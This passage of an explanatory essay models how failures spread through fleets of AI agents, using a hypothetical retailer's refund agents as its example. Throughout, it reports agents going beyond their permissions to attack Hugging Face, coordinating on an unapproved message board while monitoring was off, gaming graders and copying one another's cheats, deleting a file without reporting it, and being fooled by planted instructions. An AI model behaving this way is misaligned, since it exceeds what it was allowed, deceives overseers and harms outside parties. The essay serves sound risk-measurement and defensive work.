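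The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The instructions and the weights both reached every user, but OpenAI could change the instructions faster. This is a good reason to record each channel's speed in the dependency list, since the channel that can spread a fault to the whole fleet fastest may also be the fastest way to deliver a temporary repair.

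Going back worked because the previous version was better. It would not have worked against a weakness that both versions had.

### Faults that a staged rollout misses

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release future rule files in stages, pausing at each stage to collect data. This would very probably have stopped the July file, because the first machines to receive it would have crashed within minutes and someone would have noticed.

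A staged rollout would not have found the missing input in February. The faulty code ran without trouble for five months, as Google's did for two weeks, because nothing had triggered the fault. A staged rollout catches a fault only if something triggers it during the early stages and someone recognises the result as a failure.

For refund agents the chance of the first can be calculated. Suppose each agent handles 50 tickets a day, and the retailer runs a new model on 100 agents for three days. They will handle 15,000 tickets. If *p* is the share of tickets that contain the trigger by accident, then:

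chance that the trigger appears at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^15,000

If one ticket in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that it appears in the pilot is 78%. If one in a million does, the chance is 1.5%, and running the model on 1,000 agents for another three days raises it to only 15%. After full release, the fleet handles 500,000 tickets a day, so the one-in-a-million trigger appears about every two days. Even if the trigger appears in the pilot, the retailer has to spot one wrong refund among thousands of correct ones.

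A fraudster's message has no natural frequency of this kind. Before he writes it, *p* is zero, so no pilot, however long, will reveal it. Once he has posted it on a forum, *p* depends on how many people want to use it to get money. By then every agent may be running the vulnerable model, even if the rollout was careful.

Keeping some agents on the previous version gives only partial protection. A retailer that left 1,000 agents on the old model would have protected them against a fault that the new version introduced, as with GPT-4o's flattery. But language models in general have long been susceptible to planted instructions, and if David C is right that this weakness may never have a proper fix, the previous version has it too.

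The retailer can improve its chances by looking for triggers instead of waiting for them. CrowdStrike now tests every input field with a specific value, which would have exposed the missing field. An AI model has no such list of fields, and testers can try only a tiny share of the sentences a customer might write. Testing should continue after release because the fraudsters will keep looking for exploits. It will still miss some that an outsider could find first, and a staged rollout does not limit the losses from those.

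### A common supplier and a common mistake

A dependency list can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the retailer buys a fraud checker from a different company, built on a different model and running in a different data centre. The list shows no dependencies shared by the checker and the refund agents, yet both may accept the same forged message from the warehouse as genuine.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen made this distinction central to *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report they published on 23 November 2026. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), its announcement of the work, warns that AI systems which seem independent can have the same underlying weaknesses. As Cueto explains, the researchers separate two ways for losses to spread. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure,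 so that one disruption affects all of them. They use "correlation" for separate systems that fail alike because they have similar data, design or decision logic, even though no common provider has failed. (In the statistical sense of ρ, both make failures correlated.)

The two would look different to the retailer. If the company that hosts its model has an outage, refunds stop at 10:40 and the phones start ringing. If the agents and the fraud checker make the same mistake, both systems keep running and the dashboards show no fault. Zurich expects patterns of this second kind to emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at otherwise unconnected organisations. That could take months, and the losses would continue meanwhile.

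Most of the faults in the refund fleet are what Zurich calls concentration, since the agents run one model and use one payment tool. The researchers' advice to map dependencies beyond direct suppliers suits those faults well. It would reveal, for example, that the fraud checker's vendor rents the same model as the retailer under another name. It is less useful for systems that only make similar decisions, because they may have no common part to map.

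The report does not show how often either problem occurs. It draws on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, and 36 of the interviewees were Zurich executives. An insurer's staff know a lot about how losses spread, but they have a commercial interest in the subject. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study examines emerging vulnerabilities and does not measure the frequency or cost of failures. Its main example of a shared dependency is the CrowdStrike outage, which had little to do with AI. An earlier Zurich page, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, describes systemic risks like these as the hardest to measure.

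Researchers have begun to measure whether different models make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

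Those figures overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the model's forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even two people guessing at random would have positively correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The study gives a reason to suspect that a second supplier's model will repeat some of the first one's mistakes, but the retailer can't work out from its correlations how many forged messages would get past both the refund agents and the fraud checker. To find out, the retailer would have to send the same messages to both systems and count the ones that neither catches.

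## Measuring how many copies fail on the same trigger

The retailer can run the same kind of count within its own fleet by sending one forged message to many refund agents and checking how many pay. The agents all have the same weights, but chance and context will make some respond differently. One may have a courier record showing that nobody collected the kettle, while another has no courier data. Their instructions and permissions also differ. An agent without permission to refund electronics can't refund the kettle even if it treats the message as genuine.

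For each trigger, the retailer therefore needs to know a share:

conditional failure share = instances that fail on the trigger ÷ instances that receive it

The earlier examples assumed the share of copies that fail on the same trigger, such as the one agent in ten fooled by the forged sentence. Estimating β takes years of records, but the retailer can measure this share in an afternoon. It can do so only for triggers it already has.

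### A test with 1,000 copies and 100 triggers

Suppose the retailer starts 1,000 test instances with the same mix of instructions, tools, permissions and order records as the real fleet. Only the payments are fake. An engineer collects 100 triggers, some from past frauds and some from hired testers, and sends each one to every instance, clearing the instance's context in between. Of the 100,000 results, 1,000 are wrong refunds, so the average failure rate is 1%. Very different fleets could produce that average:

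| Result of the test | Highest share for any trigger | ρ | Loss if all 10,000 real agents receive that trigger once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 triggers fools 10 instances | 1% | 0 | $50,000 |
| Ten triggers fool 100 instances each | 10% | 0.09 | $500,000 |
| One trigger fools all 1,000 instances | 100% | 1 | $5 million |

The losses are calculated as if every agent that fails pays out its full $500. A retailer that records only the average can't tell which row applies to it.

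The ρ column follows from the shares. Call the share for one trigger *q*, and the average of *q* over all the triggers *p*. For a trigger picked at random, two instances both fail with a probability equal to the average of *q*². If they failed independently, that probability would be *p*². The difference between the two is the variance of *q*, and dividing it by the variance of a single instance's result gives the correlation:

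ρ = Var(*q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If *q* is the same for every trigger, ρ is 0. This ρ describes failures on one trigger, while the earlier ρ described failures on one day. To convert one to the other, the retailer also has to know how often each trigger occurs.

The engineer should keep the whole grid of results, with a row for each instance and a column for each trigger, because the share of instances that fail on a trigger doesn't show which ones failed. Suppose each trigger causes ten of 1,000 instances to fail, a share of 1%. If the same ten fail every time because someone gave them a faulty payment tool, the remedy is to fix those ten. A column full of failures means that the trigger works on every instance. A column that is 40% failures may mean that the trigger works on every agent with German instructions and no others.

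She should also send each trigger to the same instance several times. If 1% of agents always pay and the rest never do, the fraudster can fool at most 100 agents in the real fleet, however often he tries. But if every agent has a 1% chance of paying each time it receives the message, repeated attempts can fool more than 1% of the fleet. An agent that receives the message 50 times in a day has a 39% chance of paying at least once, so sending it that often to every agent could fool almost 4,000 of them and cost nearly $2 million.

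The number of instances she needs depends on how small a share of failures she wants to detect. If none of 20 instances fails on a trigger, the true share could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. If none of 1,000 fails, the share is probably below 0.3%, or 30 agents in the real fleet. But if a trigger fools half the fleet, the chance that none of 20 instances fails is about one in a million. To find the faults that could cost millions, it is therefore better to test 5,000 triggers on 20 instances each than 100 triggers on 1,000 each, and then retest the worst ones on more instances.

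Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures. This is fairly easy for a wrong refund but harder when an agent cheats on a more open task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared two ways of finding runs in which an agent had cheated: an AI monitor and a rule that picked out suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two cases, but the monitor found two more that the rule missed, and the rule found one that the monitor missed. Either method alone would have undercounted, and METR thought even the combined count might be far too low.

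Fake payments create another problem, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as one limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### What public tests show about copies of one model

The closest thing to this test on a current model happened by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

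Nine in 43 is a conditional failure share of 21%. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and that range assumes that the runs were independent, which they apparently weren't. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that some instances used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents pick up cheating from one another, so the exercise alone might have produced fewer than nine failures. A refund trigger with the same share would fool about 2,100 agents and cost up to $1.05 million a day.

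Much larger numbers come from public red-teaming competitions, where people win prizes for making AI models misbehave. The security company Gray Swan ran one with AISI in spring 2025, covering 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. In a November 2026 contest, participants succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two contests used different models and targets, so the lower overall rate in the second doesn't show that models have become safer.

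These rates are averages over attempts, and participants could write a new message each time. A rate of 2.8% might mean that every message works about one time in 36, or that one message in 36 works every time. These two cases are the first and last rows of the table for the retailer. In the November figures, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. They may have found messages that kept working, or they may just have been better at writing them.

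Replaying the successful messages would show whether they worked by luck or because of a fault that every copy shares. If 1,000 different messages each have a 0.3% chance of working, about three will succeed by luck, and those three will almost always fail when someone sends them to fresh instances. If three of the 1,000 exploit a shared fault, they will succeed again nearly every time. The retailer can run the same test on real frauds. When an accountant finds a message that got a wrong refund, an engineer can send it to 100 test instances the same day to learn whether the retailer has just lost $500 or will soon lose much more because the message works on other copies too.

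Some tests report success over several attempts instead of one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An independent chance of about 17% on each attempt would produce that result, but so would the model failing on the first attempt in 94.3% of the test cases and never failing in the rest. An operator would need the success rate after one attempt, after two, and so on to tell these apart.

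### How much an average cheating rate can hide

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat when no one is attacking them. According to Faisal, the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%.

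Each figure is the mean over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a mean of 4%. The 4.1% for the two Claude models could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario in which practically every copy cheats, or from a little cheating in every scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rules out the first pattern, because even if all its cheating were in one scenario, it would have cheated in only about 20% of the runs there. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%.

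The tracker's overview gives only the means, but Faisal says that Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment. A retailer choosing a model should look at those first, especially for any environment that resembles handling refunds. An environment contains two or three scenarios on average, so its figure may still not reveal one in which every copy fails. The means are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%.

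Instructions can change these rates a great deal while the weights stay the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set named the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% on average under this set, but rose in four models. A retailer that adds a stern warning to its instructions should therefore rerun its test in English and in German to check whether the warning helped.

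The study covers 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, exercise and instructions. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can't show whether a second copy of the same model would have cheated on the same exercise, which is what the operator of a fleet needs to know.

### When the checker is another copy of the worker

Many operators add a second agent to check the first. Suppose the retailer has another copy of the model review every refund before the money goes out. The first copy, the worker, wrongly approves 1% of tickets. To test the checker, engineers write 1,000 bad refunds of their own, and the checker misses 100 of them, or 10%. If the two copies fail independently, 0.1% of tickets should end in a wrong payment, or 500 of the 500,000 that the fleet handles each day.

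Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this multiplication can be wrong. His subject is software in which one family of models writes the code, defends it and attacks it to find flaws, but the mathematics is the same for refunds:

share that gets past both = worker's error rate × checker's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the tickets that mislead the worker also tend to mislead the checker. Suppose nearly all of the worker's mistakes come from forged warehouse messages, and the checker accepts those messages 80% of the time. Then both fail on 0.8% of tickets, and the retailer makes 4,000 wrong payments a day instead of 500. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is the actual share of joint failures divided by the share expected if the two failed independently. Here it is 8. A ratio of 1 means independent failures. The ratio can't go above 10 in this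 example, because at 10 the checker misses every mistake the worker makes.

Some of this would happen with any two checkers, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites Knight and Leveson's well-known experiment, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. He argues that two copies of one model should be worse, because a model tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes. He also cites evidence that models recognise and favour their own writing when they act as judges. But nobody has directly measured whether one model fails in the same places when it builds, defends and tests, and Ghanem calls this a hypothesis.

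The retailer can measure the ratio for its own pair by comparing how often the checker misses the worker's real mistakes with how often it misses mistakes the engineers invented. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after every model update.

A second copy can still be useful as a checker if it reads different inputs from the first. If it sees the order record and the amount but not the customer's message, a sentence planted in the message can't affect it. A check that doesn't use a language model is safer, such as a short program that refuses a refund unless the warehouse has scanned the parcel, because the wording of a message can't change its result. But the program checks only that one condition, and it will approve a refund if the warehouse record wrongly shows a scan.

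Every check also depends on what it compares the refund with. If someone has tampered with the returns policy, a worker, a checker and an ordinary program that all apply it will agree on the refund, so the person responsible for the policy has to notice the tampering. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. Ghanem warns that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions, so the retailer's accountant should judge a sample of refunds before seeing what the agents decided.

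### Failures that appear only in some contexts

The test with 100 triggers can't include a trigger nobody has thought of. AI developers have the same problem with misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers and users didn't intend. A misaligned model might do this in nearly every context, or only when something in its context triggers it.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It adds that catastrophic harm from this source is "likely to be mitigated", but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. For reversible harm, it argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then step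 in.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks Anthropic underestimates how widely such failures could be correlated. He says many agents might fail at once because they influence one another or because they all read the same thing. For example, thousands of agents at an AI company may work in the same codebase, and something in it could set off the same behaviour in all of them. No agent would need a hidden long-term goal, so evidence that models have no such goals wouldn't rule this out.

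Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. But he worries that many of its arguments will stop working as models become more capable, especially if developers train more of them to work in groups.

Anthropic's argument seems sound if the failures are spread out over time, but much weaker if they happen all at once. If a few instances misbehave in March and a few more in April, catching one gives the staff time to deal with the rest. The staff will also notice if thousands misbehave in the same hour, but most of the harm may be done before they can respond.

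Neither side knows what share of instances misbehave when they meet the same trigger, which would settle their disagreement. Anderson's main example is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal says roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. But Anderson notes that agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the board. The agents on it were therefore not a fair sample, and their behaviour can't show what share of ordinary agents would have joined in. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests.

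Outside reviewers haven't supplied a figure for how many copies fail on the same trigger either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the text of the report.

Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model, preferably from another family, so that whatever makes the agents misbehave is less likely to affect the monitor too. The retailer can also apply his point about shared surroundings to its own test by using altered versions of the pages that every agent reads, such as the returns policy and product reviews, as triggers alongside customer messages.

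## Testing whether failure spreads from agent to agent

A test with an altered returns policy shows how many agents fail when they all read the same bad text, but an agent can also fail because another agent already has. Suppose the retailer's refund agents hand tickets to one another with a short note. A forged message fools one agent into paying a claim. In its next note, that agent writes that the warehouse no longer scans returns, so the customer's word is enough. The agent that receives the note pays several claims without a scan and repeats the advice in its own notes. The fraudster's single message has now led agents that never saw it to pay out too.

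Correcting the returns policy removes the cause if the policy misled every agent. But if the agents misled one another, the bad advice stays in their notes even after engineers block the original message. The earlier test with 1,000 copies would not reveal this spread between agents, because those copies could not pass anything to one another.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Researchers also use it for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) notes in its analysis of AI trading systems. For agents it is:

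R = contacts per hour × chance of transmission × hours until removal

A contact here means that another agent reads what the failed agent wrote. Removal means that someone stops the failed agent or restores it to a clean state. If each refund agent sends five notes an hour, a bad note has a 30% chance of making its reader fail and pass the advice on, and the retailer takes two hours to remove a failed agent, then:

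R = 5 × 0.3 × 2 = 3

One failed agent leads to three more, then nine, then 27, and the seventh step alone would add more than 2,000. Growth slows as more notes reach agents that have already failed. But if agents pick recipients at random and no agent fails twice, an outbreak that doesn't die out early eventually reaches about 94% of the fleet. At $500 per agent, one forged message would lead to a total of $4.7 million.

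Now suppose the retailer allows each agent only one note an hour:

R = 1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

Each failure now causes fewer than one more on average, so the outbreak dies out. The expected total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 2.5 failed agents, or $1,250. In this case a per-instance limit protects the whole fleet, because the contact cap limits how many agents fail and the $500 cap limits what each one can cost.

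Faster removal has the same effect. With five notes an hour but removal after 30 minutes, R is 0.75. Neither measure prevents the failures that start an outbreak. If a forged message fools 100 agents directly and R is 0.6, about 250 agents fail in total.

The retailer can measure the 30% instead of guessing it. An engineer gives 200 fresh test instances a note from a fooled agent and another 200 an ordinary note, then sends all of them the same doubtful claim. If 33% of the first group and 3% of the second pay it, the bad note raises the failure rate by about 30 percentage points. Without the second group, she would count failures caused by the claim alone as effects of the note. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between 23 and 37 points, which puts R at 2.3 to 3.7 without the contact cap and about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. She also has to check that the fooled instances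 repeat the advice, because an agent that fails without passing the advice on does not add to R.

An attack can keep spreading despite a cap on contacts if compromised agents are removed slowly. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an attack among agents that each make five contacts per interaction cycle, while occasional clean-up clears 5% of the compromised agents in each cycle. Its version of R is between 21 and 32. A compromised agent stays active for 20 cycles on average, so even with one contact per cycle it would have an average of 20 chances to pass the attack on. A cleaned agent can also catch the attack again. The same would happen to the retailer's refund agents if engineers restored them but left the old notes where the agents could read them.

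The formula is only an approximation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more detailed version of it and warns that real fleets violate its assumptions, for example because agents share backends and defenders change their behaviour during an attack.

### When one message reaches everyone

Limits on contact have a precedent in the defence against computer worms. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* lists rate limits alongside firewalls and patching as ways to contain worms, and reports that a classic worm could reach most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, too fast for anyone to install a patch. A worm tries to connect to many machines that its host has never contacted, whereas an uninfected computer mostly returns to the same few. A limit on new connections therefore slows the worm a great deal with little effect on the computer's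 owner. A limit on handovers should work the same way for refund agents if they rarely have a good reason to hand over more than one ticket an hour.

This depends on each message having one reader. Suppose a fooled agent can add its advice to a help page that all the agents consult. A single post, which the cap allows, reaches the other 9,999 agents. At a 30% chance of transmission, about 3,000 of them fail before the first agent is due to post again. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* makes the same point about a simulated trading forum where every agent reads every post, and recommends limiting how many agents one message can reach. The retailer should therefore count readers instead of messages.

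Forbidding all notes between a retailer's agents doesn't help when the bad text comes from outside. If a fraudster puts bad advice in a product review, the agents read it directly, without contacting each other, and the retailer could lose as much money as if the advice had spread from agent to agent.

A cap also covers only the channels the operator knows about. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, the default settings let two supposedly separate environments exchange data, and cutting off the receiver's network access stopped the exchange. Ordinary documents can be a channel too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never communicated directly but read files their users exchanged. An attack planted in one document reached 60–80% of the assistants in the larger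 simulations and travelled through as many as eight in a row. The attack had help from an outside service the attacker ran, which strict control of outgoing connections would have removed. A dependency list should therefore include anything one agent can write and another can read, even if nobody designed it for messages.

### How readily agents copy a cheat

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments to measure how much agents influence one another, recording the design and predictions before each began. The experiments covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models, but 16,129 of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

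Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating, and 7% of agents working alone did it.

Other agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If a bad note had the same effect on refund agents, the 90-point difference would replace the 30% in the formula, and R would be 1.8 even at one note an hour. The retailer would then have to remove failed agents within an hour to get R below 1.

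Some of the cheating came from the instructions rather than from copying. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who saw that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Because the team members all received the same sentence, limiting contact between them would not have prevented this cheating.

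Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) gives some reason to think it would, since removing selected material from agents' conversations reduced violations from 93% to 6% in its controlled cases. A retailer that finds a wrong refund in a shared case history should probably delete the entry rather than just flag it.

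To test whether cheating would spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

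That contrast is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw. The 11% in the opening round is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of them must have started cheating without copying it, and they all had the same faulty test. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, an effect that would also make cheating grow without anyone copying a cheat. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the problem instead of the neighbours.

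The experiments also show a weakness in treating the chance of transmission as fixed, because it can rise with the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised cheating by OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%, and three raised it to 68%. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which enough stubborn agents could get a population of 50 others to adopt their opinion. The others kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were gone, because they reinforced it in one another. Removing the agent that started an outbreak may therefore not end it.

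Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which an agent found the first exploit itself. A hundred agents were working on 71 mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 in 57 minutes. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes the group had passed the grader on the other 34, so a two-hour removal time would have been much too slow.

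### Why a warning worked in another study

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reached a less alarming conclusion. The researchers studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt and spread them, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI. An AI model wrote messages carrying these ideas and kept revising the ones that spread best. The researchers tested the messages on teams of six coding agents and on chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings.

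Some of the ideas spread well. When an agent had saved one in the file that forms part of its standing instructions, it passed the idea on in 55% of its meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculate that an idea reaches a growing number of agents if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of transmission per meeting. This is equivalent to R being above 1, and at 55%, meeting two others is enough.

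But a paragraph in the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all of the spread, even after the researchers tried to write messages that would get past it. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the others to delete the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. They add that on a site where any post can reach any agent, an attacker could flood the site with posts without needing agents to spread them.

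The results probably differ mainly because of what each agent had to do. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* mostly had nothing to do with the agents' work, and passing them on took effort, which agents with tasks often got distracted from and forgot. In Vaid's teams, the cheat helped an agent finish its own task, and the shared record passed it on automatically.

Approval of a cheat also made warnings less effective in Vaid's experiments. When nothing had marked the cheat as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to two after a second. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. These warnings came from teammates, whereas the one in *Mind Viruses* was in the agent's own instructions. Neither study tested that stronger kind of warning against an accepted cheat, but Vaid's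 agents did have a rule against cheating in their instructions, and most of them broke it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), which had agents play games in groups of three, found that repeating the agents' instructions often made the spread of bad behaviour worse.

The choice of model also explains some of the difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues worked mostly with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A retailer can't assume that its own model behaves like any of these.

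Wu and colleagues give another reason not to rely on how agents respond to open persuasion. Across four model set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a half-finished harmful task as if it were work in progress, agents continued it in 40–95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they were simply asked to do the same harm. The researchers made up the unfinished work, and they did not show that the harmful behaviour could keep spreading between agents on its own.

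Vaid's results seem the better guide for refund agents. A note about whales probably wouldn't spread among them, but a note about a quicker way to close tickets is useful to every agent that reads it. If the payment system marks a refund "approved" because it is under $500, other agents may take that to mean the claim was sound. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Similarly, the retailer could mark such refunds "paid, not reviewed" until an accountant has checked them.

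### The Hugging Face attack and the Mythos 5 tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software, and many worked together to attack Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack grew. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and roughly 700 of the 1,200 that eventually used it took part in the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method and hoped to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in, partly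 because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI had switched off or weakened several safeguards to see what the models could do. It says the models ran with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring. A security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

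A contact cap that counted messages would have done little here, because every agent that found the board could read everything on it. How much the agents influenced one another is less clear. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. This high rate may partly reflect what the agents had in common, since most were copies of one model with a similar problem and had probably gone looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared an earlier board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set one up again. This suggests that their shared situation kept producing the behaviour, though the messages may have added to it.

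The UK AI Security Institute's tests later that month, run with internet access on and the developers' hacking classifiers off, raise the same question on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* lists nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and one in which GPT-5.6 Sol did. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, when a general security alert exposed it. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

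Accounts left over from earlier agents clearly helped later agents misbehave, but AISI's report does not establish how many of the later agents would have misbehaved without them. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, so those agents shared a trigger too. For the Hugging Face attack, the main set of transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a search for agents that had used the board. Estimating the chance of transmission would require a comparison group of agents with the same model and the same impossible tasks, but no board to find.

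## Checking how limited agents affect one another: the 2010 Flash Crash

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their permissions, but agents can also cause damage together when each keeps to its limits, because each reacts to conditions that the others create. The best-studied example comes from the stock market, long before today's AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The trading programs involved had limits on how fast they could sell, how much they would hold and how far prices could move before they stopped, and these limits mostly worked as the programs' owners intended.

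### The E-mini and its buyers

An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2010 each contract was worth a little over $50,000. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall in prices can sell E-minis. If prices fall, the profit on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

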